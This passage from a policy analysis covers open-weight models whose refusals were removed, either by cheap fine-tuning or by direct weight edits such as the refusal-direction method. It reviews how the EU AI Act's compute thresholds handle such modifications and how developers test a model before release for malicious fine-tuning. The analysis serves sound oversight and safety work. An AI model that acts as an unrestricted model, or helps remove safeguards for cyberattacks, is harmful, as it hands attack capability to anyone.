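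The count is a rough guide to how many such models exist. An uploader can add the tag without testing the model, and several entries may be copies of one model in different formats. The count also leaves out models whose uploaders didn't use these tags, including those that lost their refusals by accident when somebody trained them on arithmetic or customer emails. It doesn't measure how capable the models are, though one altered copy of a leading model could matter more than a thousand altered copies of small, old ones.

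Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is less clear about models that simply answer everything. In early October the site took down a modified model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that other unrestricted models from the same uploader were still on the site, as were similarly marketed models from other people. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

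Removing a single entry can't stop a skilled attacker, who can make the same change at home. But Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and someone who downloads a ready-made copy needs neither the money nor the expertise. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, drew a similar distinction when speaking to Stokel-Walker, between what determined criminals can do for themselves and mass distribution to anyone. He called the availability of such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

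The developer of one removal tool replied that removing refusals merely makes a model answer questions. The developer also said that most demand came from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the debate. Woodward accepted that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits were too small to justify the risks.

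Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction underlies much of this editing, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He favours something between full control by the developer and the removal of nearly every restriction. A security firm, for example, might want a model that analyses malicious software but still refuses to help make a biological weapon. Removing one kind of refusal cleanly could be difficult because the different kinds share so much inside a network.

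### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

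The act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but doesn't define when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. Somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that has happened, the guidelines compare amounts of training computation:

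$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

The European Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid penalising people who modify small models. By the 6*ND* rule, someone fully fine-tuning a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold after about 5 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size. For the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example, that would cost about $600,000, or half a million times as much as the run on 10,000 examples.

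If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. These can be much stricter than the ordinary test. The original in the example took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the ordinary threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The fallback is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly seven times lower.

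A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified version is presumed under the guidelines to pose it too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, and the provider is the uploader, not the company that runs the site. But the act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid for or free. A hobbyist who posts an altered model for free might therefore fall outside these duties.

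The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says that the guidelines containing the test aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The guidelines do set out how the Commission intends to enforce the act. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

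### How well computation tracks change

The table compares the one-third line with some of the modifications described earlier. The DeepSeek figure compares GPU time, which is only roughly proportional to the number of operations.

| Modification | Computation as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| Five passes over 10 examples of 1,000 tokens, after 15 trillion tokens of pretraining | 0.0000003% |
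| One pass over 10,000 such examples | 0.00007% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, trained from DeepSeek-V3 | 5% |
| **EU line** | **33%** |
| Composer 2, trained from Kimi K2.5 | about 300% |

Ten harmful examples were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but a fine-tuning job of that size on the 8-billion-weight model would use only about a hundred-millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. A direct edit to the weights may involve no training. Even if all 2,200 GPU-hours that Anthropic used on GLM-5.3 counted, they would amount to about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations at the chip speed assumed earlier, less than a tenth of the lower fallback figure.

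The compute threshold works better for changes in ability. Cursor's account of where the computation went puts Composer 2 at about nine times the threshold, so Cursor would probably count as a provider if Composer 2 qualifies as a general-purpose model on the EU market. But DeepSeek turned a general chatbot into one of the best-known reasoning models with about 5 per cent of the original GPU time, and another company doing the same training would have stayed well below the threshold.

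In principle, the rule could still apply to someone who removes a model's refusals, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Making an open-weight model willing to help with cyberattacks looks like a good candidate for such a change. However, the European Commission's own summary describes a narrower rule, under which modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. A company reading that summary would reasonably conclude that a change that takes little computation can't make it a provider, even though the guidelines allow the opposite reading.

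The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the computation threshold today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the threshold partly by the amount of new data used in such large training runs, which matters for copyright and documentation. Counting computation makes sense for those purposes, but safety depends much more on which behaviour the training changed than on how much computation it used.

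### Whether computation adds up along a chain

Suppose a base model took 100 units of computation to train, and three companies in turn each use 30 more units to modify the latest version. Each company has used less than a third of the base model's total, so none meets the criterion for becoming a provider. Together they have used 90 units, nearly three times the amount that would make a single company a provider.

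The guidelines contain no rule for adding up these contributions. They also do not specify whether the "original model" in a long chain is the first release or the version that the latest modifier started from. If it is the latter, and its inherited computation counts, each company could increase the running total by just under a third without exceeding the limit. After ten companies, the total would be nearly eighteen times the base model's.

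Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines don't settle whether successive changes by the same company are added together. The firm advises companies to keep a running total anyway, because other parts of the rules cover a model's whole life. The question matters for a developer like Cursor, which releases new versions several times a day.

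When a developer builds on existing weights, the guidelines include the computation behind those weights in the new model's cumulative total, which is measured against the threshold of 10²⁵ operations for presuming systemic risk. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and a company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The addition is 22 per cent of the original, so the company is not a provider by the one-third criterion. But the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. The guidelines do not make clear who should then notify the Commission.

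They also don't settle who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps where the modifier markets the result under its own name. The act doesn't require modifiers to report their changes to the original provider, but Orrick recommends contracts that require this and let the provider inspect the modifier's work.

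Contracts like these suit a company with a few dozen business customers but are a poor fit for weights that anyone can download, because the developer doesn't know who has them. By adding conditions, the developer could also lose its exemption from some of the documentation duties, which applies only to free and open-source licences. The guidelines allow such licences to include proportionate restrictions on especially dangerous uses, but the evidence from Hugging Face suggests that people often leave restrictions off the label when they upload a new version.

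Developers outside the EU can also clearly exclude the EU market. A company that then builds the model into a product in the EU becomes the provider, however little it has changed the model.

### Judging modifications by what they change

Researchers have proposed tests that depend less on computation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by type. Light fine-tuning and changes to the model's standing instructions would count as insubstantial, while heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) would count as substantial.

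This would count the deliberate removal of refusals as a substantial change, even when it costs little. It would also count a company's brief use of reinforcement learning to make replies shorter, but not a school's light fine-tuning on arithmetic that accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research service, considers measuring the change in behaviour instead. A regulator could compare the original and modified models' ability profiles or their answers to the same questions. The paper also discusses indirect measures, such as the amount of computation or data, which are easier to collect.

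A direct comparison should detect the effect of ten harmful examples, provided the questions include harmful requests. If the regulator always compared with the first release, the length of the chain would not matter either. It would be difficult, though, to decide how much change is too much. Safety scores shift with the random seed and the choice of test, so a rule based on behaviour would need a standard set of tests, repeated runs and a margin for noise.

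Someone would also have to run the behavioural tests. The Hugging Face study recorded 191,072 fine-tunes, too many for a regulator to examine each one, and many uploaders are anonymous. Behavioural tests may be most practical for large commercial modifications. For other modifications, much depends on what the original developer learns before publishing the weights.

### Testing a release for later modification

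The EU guidelines give developers some reason to anticipate how their models will be modified. A developer whose model meets the 10²⁵ threshold can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission considers the risk still present and in need of continual assessment. The guidelines also don't expect the original provider to foresee how very large modifications would change the risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of small ones, and the removal of refusals is one of the most predictable.

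OpenAI made the best-known attempt to test for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls the approach malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with other open and closed models.

The tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both subjects. It might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

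This test is much more informative than a refusal rate on release day. It measures the model a capable attacker could end up with, including any new abilities the attacker adds, and OpenAI probably had more expertise and computing power than most attackers would. But OpenAI was grading its own model and had an interest in the outcome. The result also applies only to the methods and rival models of mid-2025, and people can continue to train gpt-oss with better data or connect it to better software.

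Zhipu relied on a two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, rather than on a published worst-case test. A delay lets the developer correct the model while it still holds the only copy, but the benefit depends on how the developer uses the time. More refusal training would have done little against the edit that later removed most of the model's refusals. Two weeks might be enough to measure what the model can do without its safeguards and, if the results are alarming, to decide against releasing it.

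Governments have begun to run their own tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with the frontier on cyber tasks. Once weights are public, an institute can test and modify them without the developer's cooperation, so it can examine the same model an attacker would have. But by then anyone else can have the model too. To influence a release, the institute needs access beforehand, which usually depends on the developer.

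The EU has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, and require the provider to reduce the model's risks or recall it from the market. A recall could end official distribution and oblige companies in the EU to stop supplying the model, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

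### The dispute over open release

Anthropic's September 2026 study of GLM-5.3's skill at cyberattacks has become a leading argument for caution. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, made a broader argument at a conference in Barcelona in November. Kurtz said that open-weight models are nearly as good as frontier models, so advanced abilities are available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails".

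Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replied in October that there was little public evidence of serious harm from open models. This is a fair challenge, because thousands of models without safeguards were already in circulation, and a laboratory success rate doesn't measure how many additional attacks succeed in the real world. Criminals may prefer older tools that work, or lack the skill to use what the model produces.

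The public record is weak evidence, though, because someone who runs a model on their own machine leaves no log with its developer. Investigators may find malicious code without learning which model wrote it. The lack of records also makes it easy to claim hidden harm that nobody can check, so it doesn't strongly favour either side. A more serious problem for Lambert's argument is that the models keep improving. Several years with little visible harm from weaker models are only modest reassurance about one that can sometimes build a working browser attack.

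Restricting releases also has drawbacks that are easier to observe. Open weights protect privacy, support safety research, and let people build specialised models for smaller languages and trades that no large developer would bother to serve. Defenders can also use the same cyber abilities to find flaws before attackers do.

The benefit of one developer withholding a model depends on its competitors. If another company will publish an equally capable model a month later, withholding the first delays attackers by only a month. That delay may be worthwhile if software companies use it to repair flaws. A developer whose model is clearly ahead of every other open release has a stronger reason to wait, because its model would add more to what attackers can already download.

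Anthropic and Lambert are partly answering different questions, since Anthropic is describing what a new model can do and Lambert what people have visibly done with earlier ones. There is reason for some caution with the most capable models, because a company can publish its weights later if the fears prove exaggerated but can't withdraw them once the first serious case appears. Waiting achieves little for a small model that adds nothing to the abilities already in circulation, and the benefits of releasing it would usually justify doing so.
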